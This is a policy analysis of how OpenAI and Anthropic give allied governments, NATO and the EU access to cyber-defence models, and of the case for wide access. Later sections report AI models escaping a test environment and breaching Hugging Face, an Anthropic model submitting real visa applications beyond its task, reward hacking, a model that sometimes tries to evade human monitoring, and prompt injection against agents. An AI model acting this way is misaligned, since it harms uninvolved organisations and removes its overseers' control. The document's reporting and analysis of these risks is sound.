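The Five Eyes governments were the first allies OpenAI is publicly known to have approached. But by December, the clearest evidence of allies using its models to defend networks came from Poland, NATO and the European Union. Very little was public about Australia, Canada or New Zealand, and testing was still Britain's best-documented role.

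### Why the Five Eyes were a likely place to start

OpenAI does not appear to have explained why it briefed these governments first. According to Cyber Security News, its action plan includes democratic allies in general because cyber threats cross borders, a reason that applies equally to allies outside the Five Eyes, such as Japan and Poland.

OpenAI more likely chose the Five Eyes because of their existing ties. The five countries' agencies already share secret information about attackers, and much of their software comes from the same suppliers. If Britain finds a flaw in an email server that all five governments use, it can warn the others through channels that have existed for decades. OpenAI was also asking governments for threat intelligence, and these agencies have a lot of it.

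In each of the Five Eyes countries other than the United States, the national cyber security centre is part of the signals intelligence agency, which intercepts foreign communications. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, for example, belongs to GCHQ. OpenAI therefore had an obvious organisation to contact in each country. But vetting may have been more delicate, because some of these agencies also carry out the offensive operations that OpenAI's terms prohibit.

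### Why an alliance does not confer access

According to Axios, the April briefings were meant to get Five Eyes members vetted and signed up. OpenAI's approval of a team in one country does not cover a team in another. Each government also has its own rules about sending sensitive data abroad and has to agree its own contract. In September, OpenAI promised to approve every verified American government body for Daybreak Blue, but the promise does not cover other countries' governments.

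An ally's access to an OpenAI model can help a government that lacks it, provided the ally shares what it finds. If an analyst in Canberra uses the model to find a flaw in a widely used router and tells a colleague in Wellington, the colleague can install the patch without having used the model. But if she wants to examine software that only New Zealand uses, her own agency needs access.

Even a firm offer can take months to turn into access, as it did when Anthropic offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* quotes a source saying the two sides still had to agree terms and a framework for keeping the access secure. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that negotiations began in late May. By September ENISA was testing the model for defensive use only, but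 it did not have the latest version, Mythos 5.1.

OpenAI was much quicker than Anthropic to provide access. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that ENISA had GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Anthropic, because GPT-6 Astra was a general release and Mythos had never been generally available. Still, it suggests that allies can get general models quickly but should expect to wait for restricted ones.

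### The United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand

The main public evidence about Five Eyes access after April is a list of partners that OpenAI gave in June, when it updated GPT-5.5-Cyber. The list included Australia and Canada but not the United Kingdom or New Zealand.

Axios described the list in two ways. It wrote in one article that OpenAI had established partnerships "with Australia, Canada" and the others, which sounds like agreements with governments. In another, it wrote that OpenAI had expanded its partnerships with organisations in those countries. An organisation in Australia could be a bank, so the list is weak evidence that either government was using a cyber model.

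**United Kingdom.** UK AISI had GPT-5.4-Cyber for testing by 16 April, earlier than any other allied body on record. Mills (2026) lists the institute among OpenAI's partner national safety institutes in *OpenAI and NASK Sign AI Safety Partnership*. That existing partnership may be why Britain was missing from the June list, if OpenAI was mainly announcing new or expanded arrangements. There has been no comparable announcement about the National Cyber Security Centre, which, unlike UK AISI, helps defend networks, so it is unclear whether British defenders use OpenAI's cyber models.

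Early access to one model does not guarantee access to the next. UK AISI was among the first bodies outside the United States to test the original Mythos, but an insider told reporters that the institute had not received Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine.

More is known about Canada's access to Anthropic's Mythos than to OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber. BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model* reports that Evan Solomon, the federal AI minister, confirmed in June that the government had access to Mythos through the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. At the time, Anthropic was expanding Project Glasswing from about 50 organisations to about 200. Solomon said the model would help defenders understand vulnerabilities and test systems responsibly.

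The Mythos announcement named an agency and a purpose, and a minister vouched for it, while OpenAI's June list included Canada without naming an agency or purpose. Canada has not published results from either company's models, so the two cases differ only in how well the access is documented.

**Australia.** No Australian agency has been publicly linked to the partnership on OpenAI's list. The country's main cyber agency published advice about OpenAI's technology in July but did not mention a partnership or say whether it used the models itself.

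No details about New Zealand's access are public beyond the April report that OpenAI was starting to brief Five Eyes members. New Zealand may have applied without announcing it, or it may have decided that it could rely on its allies' findings.

### Australia's advice on AI agents

On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a notice about agentic AI, meaning systems that use tools and take actions with little human supervision. It was responding to the incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The agency noted that OpenAI had deliberately left off the safeguards that normally restrict such activity.

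The directorate wrote that agentic AI could become "a powerful force multiplier for cyber defenders" and encouraged organisations to keep adopting it, starting with low-risk tasks. It recommended giving agents as few permissions as possible, isolating them from other systems, recording what they do, and requiring a person to approve actions with serious consequences. It also said organisations should be able to stop an agent midway and reverse what it has done.

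Suppose an Australian hospital wants an agent to look for flaws in its patient-records software. Under this advice, the hospital would give the agent a copy of the code on an isolated computer, without passwords for the live system. The agent could propose a patch, but a staff member would have to approve it before it was installed. If the agent worked reliably, the hospital could gradually let it do more.

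The isolation also helps against prompt injection, one of the risks the directorate lists. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a code comment with an order to send passwords to an outside address. An agent with no passwords and no internet connection could do little harm even if it followed the instructions.

Having a person approve every important step takes away some of the speed that made the agent attractive to the hospital. But the directorate was advising organisations to work up to that speed gradually, and a hospital has more reason than most to do so.

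The notice also directed readers to *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, recent Five Eyes guidance. The alliance's agencies had thus agreed on advice about using AI agents, though their governments were arranging access to the models separately.

### How access spread beyond the Five Eyes

OpenAI's June list also included France, Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea and EU institutions, so its work extended well beyond the Five Eyes within about two months of the first briefings. Zorz (2026), in *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens*, reports that France's cyber agency, ANSSI, and national agencies in Germany and Poland had access by November.

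Ukraine was not on the June list, but on 23 September OpenAI offered its government access to Daybreak to protect civilian infrastructure, working with the Ministry of Digital Transformation. Ukraine's incident response team had handled nearly 6,000 cyber incidents in 2025, including attacks on hospitals, energy and telecommunications. The ministry was using Daybreak by November, according to Zorz.

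How much of OpenAI's support will go to Ukraine is not public. The summary of *OpenAI, Ukraine partner on ‘Daybreak’ program to protect power grids* (Johnson, 2026) describes a pledge of over $1 billion in subsidised tools and resources to defend Ukraine's infrastructure, but that figure almost certainly refers to the $1 billion in support that OpenAI had promised to defenders worldwide earlier that month.

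| Government or body | Agency named | Public evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| France | ANSSI | Access to OpenAI's models |
| Germany | A national cyber agency | Access to OpenAI's models |
| Poland | CERT Polska | Access from July; six flaws found in router software |
| European Union | ENISA | Four flaws found and fixed |
| Ukraine | Ministry of Digital Transformation | Using Daybreak for civilian infrastructure |
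| NATO | NATO Communications and Information Agency | Up to 300 billion tokens a month |
| Japan and South Korea | None | On OpenAI's June list |

### What 300 billion tokens a month can show

NATO gets access through its Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which runs much of the alliance's technology. The agency provides OpenAI's cyber models to what OpenAI calls NATO's "core institutions". This does not give every member government access. A British or Canadian ministry, for example, would still need its own arrangement.

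OpenAI's figure of "up to" 300 billion tokens a month is a peak, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI says NATO uses AI tools to help defend allied networks* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not specify the period. Usage in a typical month could be much lower.

Token counts also grow quickly with agents, which often send the model much of the same material again at each step. In a hypothetical run, an agent examines 50,000 tokens of code over 200 steps. If it sends all the code each time, the model processes 10 million tokens, and 30,000 such runs would reach 300 billion. OpenAI describes its figure as "raw" tokens, which may well include such repetition.

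The figure is good evidence that NATO has gone beyond a small trial, but it doesn't measure how much safer NATO's networks are. One team might use a billion tokens to find a serious flaw, while another uses the same number on an agent that keeps repeating the same steps. A third might find nothing because its software is already secure. Anyone judging the benefit would have to know which flaws NATO fixed and whether its staff would have found them anyway.

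Token counts are a fairly good measure of cost. At GPT-5.6 Sol's launch price, 300 billion input tokens would cost $1.5 million and the same number of output tokens would cost $9 million. NATO's bill would depend on the models it used and any discounts, neither of which is public. Dylan Browne, who runs the NCIA, said that studying token use would help the agency control costs, "evaluate competing solutions" and decide what to buy, so he evidently saw the choice of supplier as still open.

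NATO's Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence also used Daybreak in Crossed Swords, an exercise in Tallinn. Fox and Lion's *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month* (2026) reports that from 2 to 6 November participants built, deployed and evaluated AI agents for cyber operations, with an emphasis on human oversight. "Cyber operations" can include both attack and defence, and it is not clear whether the agents did one or both. Exercises run on systems set up for the purpose, so this one is better evidence that the centre is interested in Daybreak than that Daybreak protects real networks.

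### The ENISA and CERT-EU review

ENISA and CERT-EU, the team that helps EU institutions deal with cyber attacks, examined 27 software projects using several frontier models, including OpenAI's, and tools such as a security plug-in for Codex. Maintainers then assessed 88 potential issues and confirmed about 84 of them (95%) as real, according to Zorz.

This is encouraging because false alarms are one of the main reasons to doubt such tools. The people who judged the issues knew the software and had no obvious reason to favor an AI company.

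However, the 95% applies only to the issues that maintainers assessed. ENISA and CERT-EU may have discarded weaker findings before sending the rest on, and other reports may still have been awaiting assessment. If the models had produced 500 findings, for example, the reviewers would have had far more checking to do than the 95% suggests. The figure also does not measure how many flaws the models missed.

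Fox and Lion cites a report by The Defiant that the review tested source code instead of live applications. A flaw can be real in the code but unreachable in practice, for example because another program rejects the dangerous input first. An attacker therefore couldn't necessarily have used a confirmed flaw against an EU institution.

OpenAI also cannot claim the 95% figure for itself, because it combines the results of several models and the published total is not broken down by model. OpenAI can more directly claim credit for four vulnerabilities that ENISA found with OpenAI's models in software used across EU institutions. Fixes are available for all four.

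CERT Polska, Poland's national incident response team, got access to OpenAI's cyber models in July. By September it had used them to help find six vulnerabilities in RouterOS, the operating system on MikroTik's network equipment. Its researchers directed the work and checked the findings on real systems, and MikroTik released fixes. This is the clearest public example of an ally using OpenAI's models to fix software that people outside government also rely on.

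Mills reports that the fixes arrived before anyone exploited the flaws, but Zorz writes that CERT Polska confirmed the fixes stop the attacks it had seen, which suggests that some attacks had already taken place. The work seems to have strengthened the relationship. On 23 October OpenAI signed a research partnership on AI safety and security with NASK, the national institute that includes CERT Polska.

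### Dependence on American companies

An agency that uses a model regularly will train its staff on it and build software around it. If OpenAI then raises the price, retires the model or closes the account, the agency has to adapt. American agencies face the same commercial risks, but foreign agencies also depend on the US government, which their citizens do not elect.

A July action plan on cyber security and AI, published by the Council of the EU, acknowledged that "frontier capabilities are mainly developed outside" the Union. The European Commission told organisations to start using the AI tools already available, including open-source models, and announced a competition to encourage European companies to build more of their own. It was also working with ENISA on a plan for access to advanced models and on a secure testing platform, due by the end of 2026.

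European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Europe cannot defend itself with AI models it does not own* takes a harder line. The alliance represents smaller European technology companies, some of which would presumably benefit if governments bought European, but the worry extends beyond companies with something to sell. Jon Ferguson of the Canadian Internet Registration Authority, which manages Canada's internet addresses, told BetaKit that Mythos might owe more to clever marketing than to a technological revolution, but he thought it showed how vulnerable Canada was without its own AI capacity. A draft of Canada's AI strategy reportedly included plans for a multilateral alliance to give its members more independence in AI.

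Building a competitive model would have taken years and a lot of money, and the flaws in government software needed fixing immediately. For most allies, the practical choice in 2026 was between depending on an American company and using a weaker model.

### The June export controls on Anthropic's models

That dependence became clear on 12 June, when the US government applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had to block foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

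The government was apparently concerned about a way to bypass the safeguards that limit what Fable 5 will do in security work. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. The law firm describes the order as the first known use of American export controls of this kind. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters link Washington's closer oversight of new models to fears that military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia could misuse them.

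But the order, as Anthropic described it, applied to foreign nationals in general, so British and Canadian analysts were in the same position as those from any other foreign country. Axios reported that access to Mythos became a major topic at that month's G7 summit, so at least some allied leaders had to negotiate over a commercial product.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome "a fragile truce". Foreign users did not get everything back, because the two models returned on different terms:

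| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Suspended for everyone | Suspended for everyone |
| Late June | Still suspended | Restored to about 100 US organisations |
| 1 July | Restored worldwide | Approved US organisations only |
| September | Available worldwide | ENISA also had access for testing |

Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that the 100 or so organisations operated or defended critical infrastructure. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* adds that even after the export controls ended, Anthropic had to coordinate with the US government before giving Mythos 5 to its other Glasswing partners, including international ones.

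The order named only the two newer models, and Anthropic said its other models remained available. Canada had received the older Mythos Preview, so the controls should not have cut off the access that Solomon announced, though they could have delayed an upgrade.

OpenAI did not receive an order like Anthropic's, but such an order could still affect its foreign customers. The government's request to limit GPT-5.6 at first, which the German broadcaster DW mentions alongside the Anthropic controls, affected only a new model, whereas an order could cover models that allied agencies were already using.

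OpenAI's vetting might make such an order worse for allies. Anthropic shut out Americans too because it could not tell who was foreign, which gave American customers a reason to want a quick settlement. OpenAI knows that NATO and CERT Polska are foreign customers, and it checks the identity documents of many individual users, so it could probably cut off allied governments while leaving most American agencies connected.

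An allied agency would keep the patches already installed but could no longer use the model to examine new software. The Commission's advice to use open-source models offers some protection, because an agency that has downloaded a model and runs it on its own computers can keep using it whatever Washington decides, though it may find fewer flaws.

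## The national-security argument for wide access and the objections to it

OpenAI considered GPT-5.4-Cyber too risky for unvetted users, yet it wanted agencies, companies and utilities across the country to have models like it. It gave its reasons in the action plan it published eight days after the Washington demonstration. The argument has five steps:

1. AI models that are good at hacking will spread. OpenAI wrote that they would "almost certainly" become available worldwide, as competitors adapt and open-source models improve.
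2. The United States and its allies are ahead, but only temporarily.
3. Defenders who get the best models during this time can find and fix flaws before attackers have equally good tools.
4. Attackers already use AI, and even mid-range models help them, so keeping the best tools from defenders has a cost.
5. Trusted defenders should therefore get access widely and quickly, with stricter checks for more powerful or permissive models. OpenAI called this "controlled acceleration".

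The third step matters most. If agencies get a model but can't fix what it finds, the country has accepted some extra risk of misuse and gained very little. OpenAI did not estimate in the plan how long the lead would last or how long the fixes would take.

OpenAI also criticised limiting such models to "a very small number of approved partners". It named nobody, but Anthropic had released Claude Mythos Preview in roughly this way three weeks earlier. Baker was blunter in her CNN interview, telling Gold that OpenAI had to help everyone who needs cyber defence and "not just reserve it for the Fortune 50".

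### Anthropic's case for a narrower release

Anthropic is cautious largely because its models are good at writing exploits, including from published patches. In its research, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent security patches for Firefox, and the model built working exploits for eight by itself. It also produced eight complete attacks from 21 patches for the Windows kernel, although Windows source code is not public. Each attack gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

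The "patch gap" is the time between when a patch is published and when it is installed. Anthropic concluded that "anyone in the patch gap today faces a much larger threat than before". If everyone could use Mythos Preview, attackers could use it against offices that install patches late. According to Gold, Anthropic says a slower and more cautious approach is needed to slow the arms race that AI has started among hackers.

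A narrow release can still protect many people if the partners make widely used software. In an earlier project with Mozilla, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to find 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, and Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity. Mozilla then sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users, none of whom needed access to the model.

This works less well for software that only one organisation uses. Apple and Microsoft can't fix a state's old benefits system or a water utility's badly configured network. OpenAI's case for wide access is much stronger for such systems than for browsers.

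Anthropic's research also weakens its case for restricting Mythos Preview. Its public models could build exploits too when the company switched off their safeguards, though fewer than Mythos Preview could. The restriction therefore helps only as long as the safeguards on the public models hold and no other developer releases a similar model.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic agree

Both companies vet the users of their most capable cyber models, and both supply governments. TechInformed wrote as early as spring that the leading developers were converging on controlled distribution. In August both companies signed OpenAI's open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, along with Google, Microsoft and many security companies.

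They disagreed mainly about how many and which kinds of organisations should get access at first. Even that difference has narrowed, because OpenAI initially gave GPT-6 Cyber to only a few approved customers.

*Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*, a paper from IAPS, a think tank that studies AI policy, calls the general approach "differential access". This means helping defenders get and use AI while limiting access to the most dangerous capabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic both practise a version of it. Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, wants to go further than either and has called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere".

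### How fast the capability spreads

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and by early May Axios was describing the two models' capabilities as matched. Both companies can monitor their users and close accounts. Open-weight models are a bigger worry because anyone can download them and run them privately, and their developers can't withdraw them after release.

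Two organisations have measured how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at 6–7 months as of October 2026, based on the Chinese model GLM-5.3. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of 4–7 months that summer, down from 6–10 months for most of 2025. The two organisations used different tests and models, so the higher October figure doesn't show that the gap widened after the summer.

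UK AISI got its lower figure from short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. The higher figure comes from long simulated attacks, which the institute considers weaker evidence because it ran fewer of them and couldn't tell whether a model had stalled for lack of hacking skill or planning.

Neither estimate settles when an open model will match Mythos Preview. If the six-to-seven-month lag applied, one would have been due in October or early November. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large improvements, and UK AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will improve as much. CAISI, the American tester, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

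Attackers would face few obstacles in using these models. In tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Users of Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get around the model's restrictions, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

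Price is not much of an obstacle either. UK AISI estimates that one long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese models, compared with about $85 with older Anthropic models. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far into the network, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for $85.

Developers of open models can slow the spread a little by delaying release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai, the model's developer, released the weights only after two weeks of safety testing with vetted security partners.

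OpenAI was therefore right that these capabilities would spread, and the American lead over open models is real but short. A government that stole the weights of GPT-6 Cyber would not have to wait for open models to catch up, and OpenAI listed theft among the risks in its plan.

### Can defenders fix flaws before attackers catch up?

Mozilla is the best example of a defender making good use of early access. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, after it got Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined.

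Few government agencies could do the same. Mozilla writes Firefox, employs people who understand the code, and can send updates straight to users. An agency often has to wait for a supplier to write the patch and for another office to approve it. CISA's order gives agencies between three days and two months, depending on the flaw, but these deadlines don't measure how fast agencies patch, and they apply only to the last part of the job. The Environmental Protection Agency's old system will keep its known flaws for about two more years.

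Suppose, for example, that two agencies start trying to get access to a new closed model the day it comes out, and each has one serious flaw that the model can find.

| Step (illustrative figures) | Well-organised agency | Slow agency |
|---|---|---|
| Get approved and buy access | 30 days | 90 days |
| Find the flaw | 14 days | 14 days |
| Confirm that it is real | 14 days | 30 days |
| Wait for a patch | 45 days | 90 days |
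| Test and install the patch | 14 days | 30 days |
| **Total** | **117 days** | **254 days** |

If open models catch up after six months, or about 180 days, the first agency finishes 63 days before they do and the second 74 days after. If they catch up after only four months, the first agency finishes three days before and the second more than four months after.

A better model that found the flaw in half the time would save the slow agency only seven days, whereas getting access as quickly as the other agency would save it 60. OpenAI can shorten the wait for access, as it did when it promised to approve every verified American government body for Daybreak Blue. Most of the other delays are outside its control.

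The example is too simple, because attackers don't always need to find the flaw themselves. They can work backwards from a patch once it is public. Epoch AI reported in late October that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The code for these fixes was public, but Mozilla had not yet sent the updates to users. Even an agency that installs every update on the day it arrives would have been exposed until then.

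Software makers' protections for people who update late are becoming less effective. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the company normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix. This delay helps less when an open model can work out the flaw from the fix.

OpenAI's claim that defenders can get ahead is true for organisations that control their own software and have the staff to fix it. For others, the factors in the last two rows of the table matter more than the model.

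### Could more findings overwhelm the people who must fix them?

Several policy researchers accept the case for giving defenders priority but doubt that access is enough. IAPS's *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* points out that many defenders, especially in critical infrastructure, lack the money, expertise or incentives to use AI, or don't trust it. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends funding and technical help for open-source projects, small businesses and the operators of old industrial systems. An article in Lawfare compares restricted release to a quarantine that gives defenders time, and warns that "a head start means nothing if squandered". It calls for a programme like Operation Warp Speed, the American effort that hurried COVID-19 vaccines into use.

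Mozilla's experience is a partial answer. The company used to find AI-generated bug reports burdensome, but says this changed dramatically within a few months as the models improved and its engineers got better at steering them and filtering out the noise. Mozilla needed skilled engineers for that, however, and a small utility lacks them.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has a more modest example. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* reports that the company's ChatGPT Work product found 13 security problems on his personal website in about 15 minutes, and that dealing with them took another hour. The fixes took about four times as long as the search, even though Brockman didn't have to wait for a contractor or worry about interrupting benefit payments.

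OpenAI's later subsidies for training and technical support suggest that it accepts part of this objection. The subsidies will help most if they pay for people who can install fixes as well as people who can run the model.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models went beyond the limits of a test of their hacking ability, got onto the open internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals to measure their full ability. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, calls the incident the first publicly disclosed and verified case in which AI models compromised an uninvolved organisation from start to finish by themselves.

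OpenAI (2026) found no sign that the models were pursuing a larger goal. It concluded that they were "hyperfocused" on solving the test and had targeted Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold the answers. The company's main lesson was that security and safety must keep pace with capabilities. It tightened its internal controls, even though this slowed research, and stopped using the unreleased model involved. It also asked the outside organisations METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour.

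Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, partly because of the breach and partly because its next model, Astra, might have reached the critical threshold for hacking ability. Johnson's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI said it had trained GPT-6 Cyber to be more careful about what users intend and less prone to "reward hacking", or getting a good score by a route the tester didn't want.

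The incident supports OpenAI's argument because it is strong evidence that current models can attack real, defended organisations, which the simulated networks used in April could not establish. But it also damages the argument, because "controlled acceleration" assumes that someone is in control. OpenAI's plan mostly dealt with malicious users, and the July incident involved none. Even perfect vetting of customers would not stop a model from leaving the system that a customer asked it to test.

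Commentators disagree about how much the models' abilities were to blame. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, attributes the recent testing failures at AI companies to faulty test environments, which years-old security standards could have prevented. The models did use some previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI could not have patched in advance, but they also used login details leaked online, an old problem with well-known remedies. Thallam's explanation seems at least half right, but it is not very reassuring, since most organisations that will run these models have less security expertise than OpenAI.

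The response to the attack also gave OpenAI an argument for wider access. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then used open models of its own to investigate it. Rapid7, a security company, writes that the investigators reportedly had to analyse logs full of attack code, which a cautious model may refuse to process. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into TAC only afterwards, though it would have been an obvious candidate earlier because it hosts much of the world's open AI software.

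The public depends heavily on companies to disclose such events. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) uses the case to argue for better rules on sharing information. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California officials found the incident didn't meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European Union, whose rules don't require an independent investigation.

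Anthropic has also had failures. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy didn't load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications over several months. Anthropic reported this to the government, and the department processed none of them. In October the White House's new AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and asked a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, to design a process for this. Both companies' incidents happened during testing, so a narrow release would not have prevented them.

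### OpenAI's October blueprint

On 21 October OpenAI published *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a second set of proposals that it presented as building on the April plan. OpenAI kept the plan's central argument but now wrote of a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI gives defenders an advantage that may not last. The biggest change was to the role of government.

| | April action plan | October blueprint |
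|---|---|---|
| Main dangers | Criminals and hostile states using AI | The same, plus AI systems that go beyond their limits |
| What governments should do | Share intelligence, help set priorities and coordinate the response | Also require AI developers, hosting companies, deployers and users to secure their systems |
| Older security problems | Part of the background | Something to fix, including weak access controls and underfunded maintenance |
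| Speed of AI development | No proposal to limit it | Support for pacing, with details to follow |

In April OpenAI asked governments to cooperate with a programme it ran, but by October it was asking them to make rules that would bind OpenAI too. It also wanted public institutions to get better at testing models before release, which would give officials evidence of their own.

The blueprint addresses slow patching more completely than the April plan did, because OpenAI acknowledged that maintenance needs money. Legislatures would still have to provide that money.

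Some of the proposed duties could also help OpenAI commercially. Companies that host open-weight models for others compete with OpenAI for customers, and they would have to meet security requirements. The requirements may well be sensible, given how easily users can remove an open model's safeguards. But before adopting OpenAI's version, a government should ask smaller hosting companies how much it would cost them to comply.

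### A seller that describes the threat

OpenAI both warns governments about AI-powered attacks and sells AI-powered defence. The Hugging Face incident made this awkward position much more visible. In August, Brockman wrote in *The Defender's Window* that the incident offered "a peek into how the capabilities of a typical threat actor will evolve" and urged organisations to act. PC Gamer mocked the company as a gangster selling protection in an article headlined *OpenAI says it'd be a shame if something were to happen*.

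Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that self-serving hype about the breach pushes regulators towards the wrong fixes. A minister who believes a rogue AI outwitted its makers may spend money on more AI when better isolation of test systems would have done more good.

The financial incentives are large. The Straits Times (2026), in *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. On 3 September OpenAI announced its subsidies to help defenders counter the misuse of powerful models, and on the same day it released another such model, GPT-6 Astra, which it said could sometimes try to evade human monitoring.

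The conflict of interest is a reason to check the claim, and others have checked it. UK AISI and Epoch AI, which don't sell cyber defence, both found that open models were only months behind. The Five Eyes cyber agencies issued their own warning in June. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* interpreted it as a sign that the agencies no longer believed anyone could keep these capabilities from attackers. The August open letter is weaker support because many of its signatories sell security products.

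There is much less independent evidence on whether OpenAI's product is the best remedy. UK AISI notes that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends AI-enhanced defences, but also recommends investing in basic security. An agency could accept OpenAI's account of the threat and still decide to spend its next $100,000 on replacing an old server.

### Who decides which defenders get help?

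Under both companies' programmes, a private business decides whether a hospital or a government may use some of the best tools for protecting itself. Baker conceded in April that OpenAI should not make such decisions alone, but the law gives the public little say in them. Just Security observed in June that only California and New York had imposed enforceable duties on developers of the most advanced models, and New York's law doesn't take effect until January 2027. Both laws require companies to disclose what their models can do, but neither lets regulators stop a release or demand substantial safeguards.

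OpenAI could reply that somebody has to check applicants and that it can do so faster than a new government office. Governments don't always make better decisions about access, either. In June, American export controls led Anthropic to cut off every user of its two newest models, including defenders in allied countries.

A sensible arrangement would have governments set the criteria for access and hear appeals, while companies check who meets the criteria. OpenAI's offer of Blue to all American government bodies is a small step in this direction because it replaces case-by-case judgement with a rule, but it doesn't help a foreign hospital that OpenAI turns down.

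### Access can serve offence as well as defence

OpenAI has acknowledged that its tools could help attackers. Security Boulevard's *As Capabilities Advance Quickly OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risk* (2025) quotes the company as saying that defensive and offensive work "often rely on the same underlying knowledge and techniques".

Governments are a particular problem because some of them attack other countries' networks. OpenAI's terms prohibit government users from using TAC for offensive operations. But an intelligence agency could use the model to check its own email server and find a flaw that also exists in a rival country's server. It could then report the flaw to the manufacturer, which would protect everyone, or keep it secret and use it later. The agency would have found the flaw through defensive work, and OpenAI might never learn what it did with it.

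Widening access also creates more places where attackers could steal it. TechInformed points out that OpenAI's plan to reach small utilities through security contractors shifts some of the oversight to those contractors, and that criminals already abuse the remote-management tools such companies use. A contractor with access to both a permissive model and the networks of 50 utilities would be an attractive target.

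OpenAI's main answer is that attackers can use other models. In an earlier statement, it said it expected that any leading model in the industry could be misused. Risky Business goes further and calls the debate over restricting Mythos moot because freely available models have come so close to matching it.

That goes too far for the newest models. In the months before open models catch up, attackers have no equivalent to the restricted model, so keeping it from them matters a lot. Once anyone can download an equally good model, refusing access to an honest defender achieves almost nothing. Access should therefore start narrow for each new model and widen as open models approach it. OpenAI's current access levels work roughly like this, since Blue loosens the safeguards on older models while the newest ones require Red. This approach works least well for agencies with slow suppliers and old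 software, which need the most time to fix their flaws and would benefit most from early access.
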